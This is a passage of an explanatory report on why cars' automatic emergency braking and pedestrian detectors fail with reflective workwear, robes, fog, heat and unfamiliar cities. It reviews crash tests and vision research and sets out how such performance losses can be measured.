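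In the daytime tests with standard clothes, the Model 3 warned the driver in all five runs but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only through regenerative braking, the mild slowing of an electric car when the driver lifts off the accelerator. AAA describes this as sufficient to avoid an impact, but the car avoided the dummy in only three runs and hit it at about 26 km/h in the other two. With workwear, the car applied its emergency brakes in all five runs and avoided a collision in four.

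All four cars did better at night than their predecessors. In 2019 AAA ran the same night test on older versions of these models, four runs each, and none braked in any run. Results like these go out of date quickly, so those for the 2023 Hondas and Mazdas may be a poor guide to current models.

### Reflectors on the chest and reflectors on the legs

The newest test shows that the problem persists in some current cars. The German automobile club ADAC (2026) examined six cars and reported that their emergency braking failed with reflective workwear and reflective children's clothing. *ADAC-Studie* (Hesse, 2026) lists the cars as a Mercedes CLA, a Tesla Model Y, a BYD Seal, a Hyundai Tucson, a Dacia Duster and an Opel Astra.

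The club tested in the dark and based its procedure on the night tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Hesse reports that all six cars stopped in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary safety vest. When the dummy wore reflective workwear made to the official standard, nearly all the cars reacted too late or not at all.

All six cars detected a child dummy in dark clothes, but nearly all of them failed when the dummy wore reflective clothing and a school bag. Only the Mercedes detected a child in reflective clothing who ran into the road from behind a parked car. A human driver on a dark road would find the child in dark clothes much harder to see than the one in reflective clothing.

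The club worked out a separate reference speed for each car, so the results can show how outfits compare within one car but not how the six cars rank. A car that failed at 50 km/h might still be better than one that passed at 30 km/h. The test was also small, and the headline of dpa-AFX's news agency report *Stichprobe* (2026) uses the German word for a spot check. The school bag added reflectors but also changed the child's outline, so its shape may account for some of the effect.

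The position of the reflectors may explain why a car would stop for a pedestrian in a reflective vest but not for one in reflective workwear. Auto24's *ADAC обнаружила, что современные авто "зависают" от светоотражающей одежды* (2026), a report in Russian, relays a finding that reflectors placed low down disturb the systems. A vest covers only the chest and back, while workwear can also have reflective bands on the legs and arms.

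The Mazda CX-5 fits this account well. Both without street lighting and at 10 lux, it slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black clothes, but it never slowed for reflective strips on the limbs. The CR-V did not slow for the jacket either, so it fits the account badly. The American workwear included reflective trousers, and three of the four cars in that test coped with it. Low reflectors are therefore probably a problem for some cars, but their height is not the only thing that matters.

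The Tesla Model 3 avoided every night-time collision with an adult dummy in American workwear, while the Tesla Model Y failed to detect the child dummy in reflective clothing. These results do not contradict each other, because the two tests used different dummies, clothes and speeds, and possibly different versions of Tesla's software.

### Overexposure, fusion rules or an untrained classifier

The testers measured warnings, braking and speed. They did not have the cars' camera images or the detectors' confidence scores, so any explanation of the failures is partly a guess. IIHS says it is not clear why the Honda and the Mazda performed poorly, though Kidd thinks the moving strips "probably confounded their sensors". According to Hesse, the German club suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors. The failures have at least three possible causes, which can combine.

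**Overexposure.** A camera behind the windscreen sits fairly close to the headlights, so a retroreflective strip sends a lot of their light into it. Suppose the strip is 200 times as bright as the black cloth around it. If the camera sets its exposure for the cloth, the strip is far brighter than the maximum a pixel can record, and light scattered inside the lens spreads the glare over neighbouring pixels. If it sets its exposure for the strip, the cloth and the body inside it disappear into the dark background. Many car cameras combine several exposures, which reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

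The day and night results favour this kind of explanation. The Accord stopped every time for the workwear by day and never at night. By day the headlights add little to the sunlight, so the reflective bands do not stand out nearly as much. The failure must therefore involve how the clothes look under headlights, rather than their unfamiliar colour or cut as such.

Glare alone does not explain the Mazda CX-5's results. A reflective jacket has a much larger reflective area than a set of strips, so it should cause more glare, but the CX-5 slowed for the jacket and not for the strips. The ordinary safety vest caused no trouble for any of the six cars in the German test. The Forester, which did best in the first test, detects what is ahead with a pair of cameras, so cameras can evidently cope with these materials.

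Many cars combine a camera with radar, and the software needs a rule for when the two disagree. A car that braked for every radar reflection would brake for signs and metal covers in the road, so manufacturers may require the camera to confirm that the object is a person before the car brakes hard.

A few thin strips should hardly change how a body reflects radar. If so, any radar on the car would have detected much the same object whatever the dummy wore, and a car that braked on radar alone would have treated all the outfits alike. The camera's output must therefore have changed first. The fusion rule can make a camera failure worse or better, but the failure is unlikely to start there.

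In the Malibu's five night runs with the dummy in workwear, the two earliest warnings came when the dummy was 18.1 and 15.8 metres away. In those same two runs, the car braked latest, at 6.1 and 6.5 metres, and they were the only two in which it hit the dummy. The software apparently detected something early but was slow to trigger the brakes. Two runs prove very little, but a simple failure to detect the dummy would not produce this pattern.

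The third candidate, **a classifier that has not learned such outfits**, is closest to the hypothetical car. If the training data contained few people in reflective workwear at night, the detector may have learned little about what they look like under headlights. It might even have learned to treat low reflectors as evidence against a person, because on most roads they belong to marker posts, barriers, trailers and parked cars.

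The log-odds weights used earlier for body shape and clothing show how this could happen. Suppose low reflectors appear on 1% of people and 20% of other objects in the night-time training images. A low reflector then has a weight of ln(0.01 / 0.20) = −3.00, and its absence a weight of ln(0.99 / 0.80) = 0.21. As before, half of the candidate boxes contain people, and a visible body shape adds 2.20.

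Suppose the detector reports a person when the probability is above 0.5. A child in dark clothes with a clear body shape scores 2.20 + 0.21 = 2.41, a probability of 0.92, and is detected. The same child with reflective bands on the legs scores 2.20 − 3.00 = −0.80, a probability of 0.31, and is missed. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the strangest result of the German test without assuming a fault in the camera. They would also explain why the detector has no trouble with an adult in a vest, who has reflectors only on the chest.

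This explanation seems the most plausible of the three for the cars that stopped for a vest but not for workwear. It is less convincing for the CR-V, which did not slow for reflective material anywhere on the body. Glare may play a larger part in that case. Different manufacturers use different cameras and training data, so there may well be no single cause.

The German club's experts also say, according to Auto24, that an ordinary software update could improve cars already on the road. A successful update would not show what caused the fault, however. Software also controls the camera's exposure and applies the fusion rule, so an update could fix any of the three problems.

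Testers could narrow down the cause without a manufacturer's help. They could give the dummy matt white strips in the same places as the reflective ones. If the car still fails to brake, the pattern of strips is the cause, and if it brakes, the brightness is. They could also put the reflective strips only on the legs in some runs and only on the chest in others. The manufacturers could learn more by replaying the recorded camera images. If a person can make out the dummy in them, the camera is working and the fault lies later in the system.

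In the meantime, the German club advises pedestrians to keep wearing reflective clothing because it makes them much easier for human drivers to see. That advice is sound, since automatic emergency braking (AEB) is only a backup for the driver.

### What a pass with the standard dummy shows

In the American institute's standard test, both the adult and the child dummy wear a black shirt and blue trousers. The test shows only whether a car can detect one outfit on one kind of dummy. It does not measure which cues the detector uses, so a pass does not establish that the car would stop for other clothes. The hypothetical car would pass because the dummies wear trousers, just as its detector scored well on the home test set.

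The ratings of real cars are also a reason for some caution. Before 2024 the institute rated night-time performance separately, and the Forester earned its top rating, "superior", while the CR-V earned "advanced". These ratings put the two cars in the right order, but they would not have led a buyer to expect that the CR-V would hit the dummy in 84% of the clothing runs. Differences in lighting, rather than clothing, may explain part of the gap between the ratings and this result.

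The progress since 2019 raises a related doubt. IIHS says that carmakers are already working on night-time detection in response to its ratings, and a manufacturer that develops a system to pass a test will naturally use dummies like the ones in the test. The 2024 Accord braked for the standard dummy in three night runs out of five, where the older model had never braked at all. With workwear it was back to none out of five. At least for this car, the improvement did not carry over to the other outfit. (The official test protocols do not yet require reflective clothing.)

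A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems when there are few runs. The Camry avoided a collision in all five night-time runs with each outfit, but a car that avoided only 55% of such collisions would still score five out of five about one time in twenty.

Together, the three tests are strong evidence that clothing alone can determine whether a car brakes. The best evidence is the comparison of the black outfit with and without strips, because the car, speed, lighting and clothes underneath were the same. None of the tests shows that a detector had learned a spurious cue, because glare could cause the same failure even if the detector had learned the right cues.

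The results also do not predict how a car would respond to someone in a robe or a veil. Both American tests dressed the dummy in trousers every time, so they never removed the cue the hypothetical car relies on. A robe hides the legs and their movement and widens the lower half of the outline, but ordinary cotton does not reflect headlights back into the camera as reflective strips do. A car that fails with reflective strips might therefore have no trouble with a robe, and the Forester's near-perfect record with four outfits does not guarantee that it would stop for a pedestrian whose clothing has a different shape.

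Testers could use the same method to answer the question directly. They would dress the dummy in a robe and in trousers of the same dark cloth, alternate the two outfits through the night, and repeat the runs by day. Suppose that a car avoids 90% of collisions with the dummy in trousers and 60% with the dummy in a robe. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the testers would need about 30 runs per outfit. That is six times as many as the American Automobile Association made, and with only five runs per outfit they would usually miss the difference.

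## What a new culture or climate changes in the image

The dummy tests changed the pedestrian's clothes and kept almost everything else the same. When a car moves to another country, the clothes, streets, weather and light all change at once, and any of these changes can make it miss a person. The person may look different, as when a robe covers the legs. The surroundings may look different, as when people walk in the road instead of on the pavement. The sensor may also record the same person and street differently, as when fog washes out the picture.

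### Why a cue fails while the label stays true

In each of these cases, the right answer for the image is still "person", but the amount of information a cue gives about that answer changes. The table shows the weight that familiar clothing, the stronger cue in the two-cue example, had in the training city and the weights it should have elsewhere.

| Place | People showing the cue | Other objects showing it | Weight if visible | Weight if missing |
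|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training city | 98% | 2% | +3.89 | −3.89 |
| Half the people wear robes | 50% | 2% | +3.22 | −0.67 |
| Shops hang clothes along the street | 98% | 20% | +1.59 | −3.69 |
| Fog hides half of all clothing | 49% | 1% | +3.89 | −0.66 |

The detector uses the weights in the top row everywhere. Among robes or in fog, failing to detect clothing is only weak evidence that no person is present, but the detector still subtracts 3.89 and misses people. In the street of clothes shops, detecting clothing is much weaker evidence of a person than it was at home, but the detector gives it the same weight and raises false alarms for coats on a rail.

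Unlike a robe or a rail of coats, thick fog can remove information from the image. If a pedestrian's pixels are the same grey as the mist around them, more training images will not help, and the car has to slow down or use another sensor. In the other two cases, the picture is as clear as before, so a human can still give the right answer and a detector could learn to.

### Wedding photographs, soap and candles

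Researchers first measured the effect of geography on image classifiers, which name the main subject of a photograph without drawing boxes. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) estimated where the pictures in two large training sets, Open Images and ImageNet, came from. Of the Open Images pictures they could locate, about 32% came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%. The United States' share of ImageNet was higher, at about 45%.

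The team then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet often labelled these men as chain mail, a kind of armour. It also gave the correct label a much lower probability than it did for bridegrooms in the standard test set. The team published plots of these probabilities but no accuracy figures, so it is hard to judge how much accuracy fell.

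When the researchers mapped which pixels most affected the answer, the map highlighted the man's face and not his clothes in every case they examined, even though an embroidered wedding coat could well resemble chain mail. Such maps show where a change would alter the answer most, but not how the network used those pixels. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer which cue a model relied on from the kind of mistake it makes.

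*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six recognition systems, five of them commercial, on photographs of household objects. The photographs came from Dollar Street, a collection that covers 264 homes in 54 countries and records each household's income. The researchers counted an answer as right if any of the system's top five labels matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those with incomes above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso.

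All six systems labelled soap in a Nepalese home as food. For soap in a British home, several named the sink or the bathroom, and one named a soap dispenser. DeVries and colleagues concluded from examples like these that objects look different across homes and also turn up in different settings, as when a toothbrush is kept in a home without a bathroom. They did not measure how much each difference contributed to the errors.

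Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023), in *GeoNet*, gave this distinction a mathematical form. Let y be the label, f the object in the foreground and b the background. If f and b together make up the whole image x, and are independent of each other once the label is known, then

P(x, y) = P(b|y) · P(f|y) · P(y)

A change in P(b|y) is a context shift, where the surroundings, such as kitchens or marketplaces, look different. A change in P(f|y) is a design shift, where the object itself, such as a candle, has a different shape. A change in P(y) is the label shift described earlier, also called prior shift.

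They trained the same network, a ResNet-50, on photographs from the United States or from Asia and tested it on both.

| Task | Trained and tested on US images | Trained on US, tested on Asian images | Trained and tested on Asian images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 kinds of scene | 56.4% | 36.3% | 49.6% |
| 600 kinds of object | 56.4% | 37.0% | 60.4% |

The last column helps check whether the test images from the other region were simply harder. The object images were not, since the network trained on Asian images scored 60.4% on them. For scenes, about 7 of the 20 lost points could be due to harder test images or to noisier labels in the Asian training set.

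To remove the prior shift, the researchers evened out the number of pictures in each category. The US-to-Asia drop then shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for scenes and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects. Most of the loss therefore remained, although the balanced set also left out about a quarter of the categories. The researchers attribute the remaining loss to context and design but give no figure for either. Accuracy fell a good deal on animals, which look much alike everywhere but live in different landscapes, and on equipment such as brooms and sewing machines, whose design varies. It fell least on food such as bottled water and ice cream, which varies little in context or design.

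The formula's independence assumption is doubtful for pedestrians. Long white robes tend to occur with strong sun, pale walls and dusty roads, so a detector could learn the combination and fail when only the robes or only the surroundings are present. The formula also has no separate term for the sensor, so a dirty lens would change both P(b|y) and P(f|y) even if the street and the people stayed the same.

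In *Exploring Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, Gustafson, Richards and colleagues came closer to measuring individual causes. Annotators marked how each of about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures differed from typical pictures of the same object, choosing from 16 factors such as colour, shape and background. The researchers then checked which factors were unusually common among the mistakes of the image-and-text model CLIP. CLIP's accuracy fell by as much as 25.7% across income levels. In pictures from low-income homes, its mistakes were most strongly associated with unusual texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting.

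Dark lighting is partly a sensor problem, because a camera records less light and more noise in a dim room. But image resolution explained almost none of the errors. Gustafson and colleagues note that their method finds associations but cannot prove causes.

Some of the measured loss may also come from the labels. In Dollar Street, a picture labelled "refrigerator" may show clay pots that a family uses to keep food cool, and people may disagree about whether that label is right. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) relabels the collection by what each object is for, on the grounds that many datasets rely on Western categories. Pedestrian detection mostly avoids this problem, because people agree that a woman in a veil is a person.

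### What recent vision-language models add

The experiments above used older models, and current ones were trained on far more pictures. Nobody seems to have repeated the household-object test on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Recent studies by region mostly test whether models can identify where a photograph was taken instead.

*Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 810 pictures from around the world. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average accuracy, 56.3%, and models scored up to 42.7% higher in some regions than in others. Web search and longer reasoning did not reliably help when a picture had few visual clues. *TimeSpot* (2026), which tests whether models can infer place and time from a picture, also found large differences between countries. Many models were almost perfect on Ireland, Switzerland and the Netherlands. Some, including o4-mini, were almost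 perfect on some countries and failed completely on others.

*TimeSpot* suggests that large geometric features, such as a horizon or shoreline, carry over between places better than inland textures and vegetation, which change with region and season. If the same held for people, body outline would be a better cue than clothing. But uneven geolocation accuracy is only weak evidence about which pedestrians a model would miss, because a model that can't tell Poland from Czechia may still detect every pedestrian in both.

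Most of the evidence on recognition itself is still about older models. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026), which uses captions to estimate the geographic make-up of image datasets, cites the finding that CLIP does worse as income falls. Kalluri and colleagues found that pretraining on as many as 3.6 billion images raised accuracy on Asian scenes but did not close the gap to a model trained on labelled local images. A car's detector in 2026 probably loses less accuracy than a ResNet-50 did, but no published figure shows how much less.

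### Robes, veils, headgear and loads

No published experiment appears to have compared how well a detector finds people in robes or veils and people in trousers under the same conditions. The nearest evidence concerns legs and comes from *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The dataset records the position of 17 points on each body, such as the ankles and hips, and whether each was visible.

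With a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed an average of 22.5% of pedestrians. Hiding a point on the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. The miss rate was 6.8 points higher for people with straight legs held close together than for people with bent or separated legs. These differences remained when the researchers excluded pedestrians who appeared small in the image.

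A long robe hides the knees, often the ankles, and usually the gap between the legs. The 21-point figure probably overstates how much more often detectors would miss people in robes, because a pedestrian with hidden legs in this dataset is typically standing behind something, such as a parked car. The object hides part of the body's outline, whereas a robe has its own outline, which reaches the ground.

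The scoring may add to the difference. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the annotator's box by at least half of their combined area. If the annotator's box covers the whole body and the detector's box covers only the visible top 40%, the person counts as missed. This would not happen with a robed person in the open. The 6.8-point difference for closed legs may be a better guide to the effect of a robe, since those people were not necessarily behind anything, but a robe changes the outline far more than a stance does.

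The detectors also differed greatly in how much they depended on visible legs. The best, Cascade R-CNN, missed 5.6% of people overall, and a hidden left ankle raised its miss rate by about 6 percentage points. YOLOv12-X, a general object detector that the team had not trained further on pedestrians, missed 18.9%, and a hidden left ankle raised that by about 33 points. A smaller version of YOLOv12 depended less on visible legs after the team trained it on pedestrian images, so detectors don't have to rely on legs so heavily to find people.

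Carried loads have a less predictable effect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that pedestrians with bent elbows, who are often holding a phone, carrying something or pushing a cart, were easier to detect than those with straight arms, whose miss rate was 4.9 points higher. That result covers loads in the hands on European streets. A basket on the head or a large bundle across the back changes the outline of the head and shoulders, which is often all a camera can see in a crowd. A wide hat or a veil changes the same area. Hiding the eyes, ears and nose had a modest effect, which suggests that a face veil alone might matter little, though covering the nose does not change the shape of the head as a hat does.

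Clothing can vary in fabric as well as shape. Ono photographed 84 garments outdoors with the clothing-detecting camera described earlier, and it correctly detected 71 of them. The camera relies on how common fibres reflect light, and its 13 failures show that even this cue does not cover everything people wear.

The most direct study of regional dress concerns re-identification, in which software matches pictures of the same person from different cameras. *A Culturally-Aware Benchmark for Person Re-Identification in Modest Attire* (Sedighi Moghaddam, Anvari and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 117,455 images of 1,847 people in Iran and Iraq, taken in places including a university campus, a mosque, shops and a religious procession. A leading model, SOLIDER, scored 50.75 points lower on these images than on Market-1501, a standard dataset from Beijing, and 23.01 points lower than on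 MSMT17, another standard dataset.

The two older datasets differ by almost 28 points, so much of the bigger drop may have nothing to do with dress. The new images also included awkward camera angles and abrupt changes of light. More importantly, re-identification is a different task from detection. Re-identification software has to tell one person from another, which is hard when most people wear black, as they did at the mourning ceremonies in the dataset. A detector only has to tell people from everything else, and a crowd in similar clothes could even make that easier.

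Ordinary detectors may have worked reasonably well. Sedighi Moghaddam and colleagues used off-the-shelf software, including YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, to draw the first boxes around people, which human annotators then corrected. That would have made little sense if the software had missed most of the people in hijabs and long coats, but we can't tell from this whether it missed 2% of them or 20%.

Several groups have built datasets for local clothing or roads:

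- *AI-based Pilgrim Detection using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used 622 images from Mecca and Medina to train detectors to distinguish women, male pilgrims and other men.
- *Person Monitoring by Full Body Tracking in Uniform Crowd Environment* (2022) concerns the tracking of individuals where most men wear a white kandora (an ankle-length robe) and most women a black abaya (a loose overgarment).
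- *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Perception* describes a driving dataset made for the United Arab Emirates and compares versions of the YOLO detector in simulation.

The existence of local datasets shows that local engineers consider standard data insufficient. Good results after local training would show only that a detector can learn to recognise people in local clothing, which few people doubt. To measure the harm, researchers would need to test a detector with no local training and report its miss rate separately for each kind of dress on the same streets.

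### Where people walk and what they ride

A detector can use the road around a person as a cue even if its designers meant it to judge only the person. Most detectors first turn the whole image into a grid of features and then examine the part of the grid for each candidate box. As *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors* (2022) explains, each feature already combines information from a wide area of the image, so cropping the grid does not remove the surroundings. Only designs that cut the box out of the original image, such as the early detector R-CNN, avoid this.

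Position can therefore raise or lower the score for a person. Suppose that in the training city only 2% of people are in the carriageway away from a crossing, compared with 6% of other upright shapes, such as cones and barriers. That position has a weight of ln(0.02 / 0.06) = −1.10, so it lowers the score. In a city where the figure is 30% for people and still 6% for other shapes, the right weight is ln(0.30 / 0.06) = +1.61, so the same position should raise the score.

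Different clothing makes this worse. In the two-cue example, a robed person with a clear body shape scored −1.69, a probability of 0.16. If the detector also applies the old position weight, the score falls to −2.79 and the probability to 0.06.

It is uncertain how much walking habits differ between countries. Wang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China*, call crossing on red a particularly serious problem in China. They cite a study in the city of Yulin in which 23.3% of people walking alone and 29.8% of those in groups crossed on red. But they also cite a study in Lille, France, in which about a third did so, and an American poll in which only 13% said they had never jaywalked. The studies used different methods, and together they don't support a sharp contrast between China and the West.

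When many people step into the road together, those in front hide those behind, and the car cannot easily predict who is about to move. People who cross away from marked crossings also tend to do so where traffic is faster, so the detector has to find them from farther away, when they take up fewer pixels.

Unfamiliar vehicles cause a similar problem. Someone pedalling a cargo tricycle or pushing a tall handcart forms a single outline with the vehicle, and the load may hide everything below the chest. A detector might label both as one vehicle or fail to recognise them. If it labels them as a vehicle, the car should still brake, but it may predict the wrong speed and path. It may also fail to predict that the rider could suddenly jump off.

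### Snow, dust, glare, rain and fog

Weather can change the person, the surroundings and the recording at once. People wear heavy coats in the cold that hide the waist and arms, and bare legs in hot weather can fail to match a trouser cue, just as a robe does. Snow covering a dark road makes a dark coat stand out more and a pale one less. Falling snow and rain put moving specks and streaks in front of people. Low sun can overload part of the camera's sensor, and a film of dust on the lens scatters light across the whole image.

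Fog has the simplest mathematics. The contrast between a person and the background shrinks with distance d according to

C(d) = C₀ · e^(−βd)

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air and β depends on the density of the fog. If visibility means the distance at which 2% of the contrast remains, β is about 3.9 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a person 25 metres away keeps about 38% of their original contrast, and a person 50 metres away keeps 14%.

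Clothing affects the starting value, C₀. Fog in daylight is bright, so a white robe has little contrast with it even at close range, while a black abaya has a lot. On an unlit road at night, the white robe has more contrast. In a city where men mostly wear white and women mostly wear black, a vision system could therefore miss more men on a foggy morning and more women on a clear night. A developer who looked only at the daily average might see no difference.

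Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, tested how fog and darkness affect the detection of different pedestrians. They started with FACET, a set of 32,000 real pictures in which annotators had recorded attributes of 50,000 people, and darkened the pictures artificially. DETR, a detector trained on everyday photographs, generally did best on people with the lightest skin and worst on those with the darkest.

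The pattern mostly reversed when the team kept only pictures in which everyone had the same skin tone, so who else was in the picture evidently affected the result. Because real photographs mix so many influences, the team moved to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where they could keep the town the same and change only the pedestrian or the weather.

The CARLA simulations covered ten kinds of pedestrian and five levels of fog, with about 1,000 images for each combination. The measure was recall, the share of pedestrians detected, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the predicted boxes had to match the true ones. Recall generally fell as fog thickened. Gender and skin tone made little difference, but DETR consistently did worse on pedestrians with small bodies (children).

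| Fog level in the simulator | Largest recall gap by body size (points) | Largest recall gap by gender (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.45 | 4.71 |
| 25% | 7.85 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 5.14 | 2.42 |
| 75% | 3.24 | 1.43 |
| 100% | 4.95 | 2.27 |

The gaps mostly narrowed as fog thickened, but this was hardly an improvement for children, because a detector that finds fewer people of every kind leaves less room for a difference between them. The researchers also compared the detector's confidence at different distances and found no disadvantage for small bodies close to the car. That fits the simple explanation that a distant child occupies too few pixels.

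Pathiraja and colleagues could not determine whether clothing affects detection, because they compared pedestrians in similar clothes to keep clothing from distorting the results for skin tone and body size. They suspected that the colour and type of clothes, umbrellas and raincoats could also matter, but had no data on the same person in different clothes. CARLA offered only about 50 ready-made pedestrians and no easy way to change their clothes. The results also come from one detector and simulated fog, so the finding about children is more likely to hold for other detectors than the exact size of the gaps is.

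### When a warm body stops standing out

A person shows up in a thermal image only if their outer surface is warmer or cooler than what lies behind them. A simple model shows how this depends on weather and clothing. Suppose skin is at 33 °C and the background is at air temperature. Then

contrast = k · (33 °C − air temperature)

where k is the share of the difference between skin and air that remains at the outer surface of the clothes. Suppose k is 0.6 for light clothes and 0.2 for a heavy coat.

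| Air temperature | Contrast in light clothes | Contrast in a heavy coat |
|---|---|---|
| −20 °C | 31.8 °C | 10.6 °C |
| 0 °C | 19.8 °C | 6.6 °C |
| 20 °C | 7.8 °C | 2.6 °C |
| 33 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 40 °C | −4.2 °C | −1.4 °C |

People dress for the weather, so the realistic comparison is between someone in a heavy coat at −20 °C, with a contrast of 10.6 degrees, and someone in light clothes at 20 °C, with a contrast of 7.8 degrees. The coat cancels most of the extra contrast that the cold air would provide, although an uncovered face remains a small warm patch. Insulating clothes had a similar effect on the firefighters in the thermal test described earlier.

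The contrast vanishes near 33 °C and reverses above that. At 40 °C a person is cooler than the air, and a sunlit road can be much hotter still, so the body appears as a dark shape on a bright background. A detector trained to look for bright shapes then relies on the wrong cue, even though the outline may be clear. The temperature model ignores wind, sweat and sunshine on clothes, all of which can shift the temperature at which the contrast reverses by several degrees.

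A car can encounter these changes without going anywhere new. Over a year, the clothes people wear, the leaves on the trees and the hours of daylight on a single street can change enough to cover several rows of the table. Engineers call such gradual change drift. A thermal detector trained on footage from January to March could get steadily worse until July without obviously failing on any single day. Testing it on images from the same three months would not reveal the problem.

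Very hot objects can also hide a person indirectly. Parker (2026), in the online news article *Not a Software Bug or Hack*, describes research presented at the NDSS security symposium. A thermal camera converts the temperatures in a scene into a limited number of brightness levels. If it spreads 256 levels evenly over a range of 10 to 40 °C, a person 5 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by about 43 levels. If a 300 °C object then enters the scene and the camera stretches its range to include it, the difference shrinks to about 4 levels.

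According to Parker, heat sources reduced the average precision of pedestrian detection by up to 50%, and by up to 45% in two models that combined thermal and ordinary images. These are the worst results from particular tests and do not predict how often a car would fail in a hot country. Hot surfaces, industrial machinery and reflections could also distort the image by accident, according to the article.

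### Separating climate from culture

A comparison between two places usually cannot show whether climate or culture caused a loss in performance. In GeoNet, for example, the United States and Asia differ in climate, culture and wealth. Benchmarks that compare driving footage from different countries have the same limitation, because they measure the total loss without separating its causes.

Suppose the hypothetical car's detector has the following recall for each combination of clothing and weather.

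| | Cool, clear air | Hot, dusty air |
|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 95% | 88% |
| Robe | 85% | 70% |

The car's recall is about 95% at home, where nearly everyone wears trousers and the air is clear, and 79% in the hot, dusty city, where half the people wear robes. The developers would see the same 16-point drop if robes made no difference and dust lowered recall to 79% for everyone. In that case, collecting thousands of pictures of robes would be a waste of money.

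In the full table, dust lowers detection by 7 points for people in trousers, and a robe lowers it by 10 in clear air, but together they lower it by 25, more than the sum of 17. This can happen when either change alone leaves a person's score just above the threshold, but both together push it below. Separate tests of robes in good weather and of dust with the usual dummy would then both underestimate the danger.

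The easiest useful comparison is within the new city. Where people in robes and people in trousers share a street, the same video frame contains both, with the same camera, light and dust. Testers can compare the two groups' miss rates after matching people for height in the image, position in the road and how much of the body other objects hide. Matching is necessary because the groups may differ in more than clothes. For example, if most people in abayas are women and most people in trousers are men, average height could account for some of the gap.

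To fill in the left-hand column, the testers need footage of people in robes in clear, cool air, and ordinary footage from the training city has hardly any. Volunteers could cross the same road in both outfits, in random order, and repeat this on clear and dusty days. This would be a version of the robe-and-trousers dummy test with weather added. Comparing summer and winter footage from one city is a poor substitute, because people change their clothes with the weather. A simulator could fill all four cells quickly if its robes looked realistic and moved like real cloth.

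Wealth can confound a comparison even when it accounts for clothing and weather. Income and geography overlap in the Dollar Street photographs, but DeVries and colleagues found signs that income mattered apart from geography. On the road, money pays for street lighting, painted crossings and pavements wide enough to walk on. Two hot cities with the same styles of dress could therefore have quite different miss rates at night because one has more working street lamps.

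## Measuring how much performance is lost in a new place

The developers of the hypothetical car need to know how much performance it loses in a new city before they can ask whether robes, dust or dark streets cause the loss. They can measure the loss by running the same detector on labelled footage from the training city and from the new one. The measured loss depends on several choices, such as the score threshold and which people are in the footage. Careless choices can hide most of a real loss or show a loss where none exists.

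### One detector and one set of rules

The developers first freeze the detector by fixing the network's adjustable numbers, the size of the images it receives and the rule for merging boxes. They then film both cities with the same camera, and human annotators draw boxes around the people. Finally, the developers compare the detector's miss rates in the two cities.

The annotators in both cities need to follow the same rules. Pedestrian benchmarks often count only people who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. If the annotators in the new city also mark people who are 30 pixels tall, the detector will score worse there even if it works just as well.

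The shape of the boxes matters too, because detections usually have to meet the 50% overlap rule described earlier. In some datasets every box has the same proportions, whatever the person's pose. Suppose the home annotators make every box 41% as wide as it is tall, and the detector has learned to do the same. If the annotators in the new city draw tight boxes, someone standing upright might get a box only 20% as wide as it is tall. The two boxes then overlap by 20/41, or 49%, so the person counts as missed even though the detector found them.

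A human should draw or at least check every box. If software draws them, anyone the software misses is absent from the answer key, and the test cannot count that person as missed. A detector with the same weakness for robes as the labelling software could then get a perfect score. (Some methods estimate accuracy without any labels, but developers still need a labelled sample to check them against.)

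The developers also have to hold the false-alarm rate constant. Suppose that at home a threshold of 0.5 gives a miss rate of 5% and one false alarm per ten images. In the new city, the same threshold gives a miss rate of 12% and three false alarms per ten images. If the developers raise the threshold to return to one false alarm per ten images, the miss rate rises to 18%. The loss is therefore 7 percentage points at a fixed threshold but 13 at a fixed false-alarm rate.

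Both figures are useful. A car that kept its old settings in the new place would miss 12% of people and brake for more shadows. The 18% figure measures how much harder it has become for the detector to tell people from everything else.

### Summary scores and what they hide

Researchers often want a single number that does not depend on one threshold. The usual choice for pedestrians, which Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Pedestrian Detection*, also use, is the log-average miss rate. Testers vary the threshold and note the miss rate m at false-alarm rates f between 0.01 and 1 per image. They usually take nine rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and calculate

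log-average miss rate = exp[ (1/9) · Σ ln m(fᵢ) ]

This is a geometric mean, so miss rates of 40% and 10% average to 20%, not 25%. A lower score is better. Even the strictest end of the range would be far too lax for a car that braked for every box, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second would produce a false alarm every ten seconds. The range is good for comparing detectors, but the score is not the share of people a car would miss.

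Average precision, which several of the studies described earlier used, needs one more term. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct. As the threshold falls, recall r rises and precision p(r) usually drops, and average precision is the area under that curve:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this score over all object classes. Many benchmarks also average it over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%.

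Average precision can hide missed people. A detector that finds 80% of pedestrians without a single false alarm, but never finds the rest however low the threshold, has an average precision of 0.80. A detector that finds every pedestrian, but gets one in five of its boxes wrong at every threshold, also has an average precision of 0.80.

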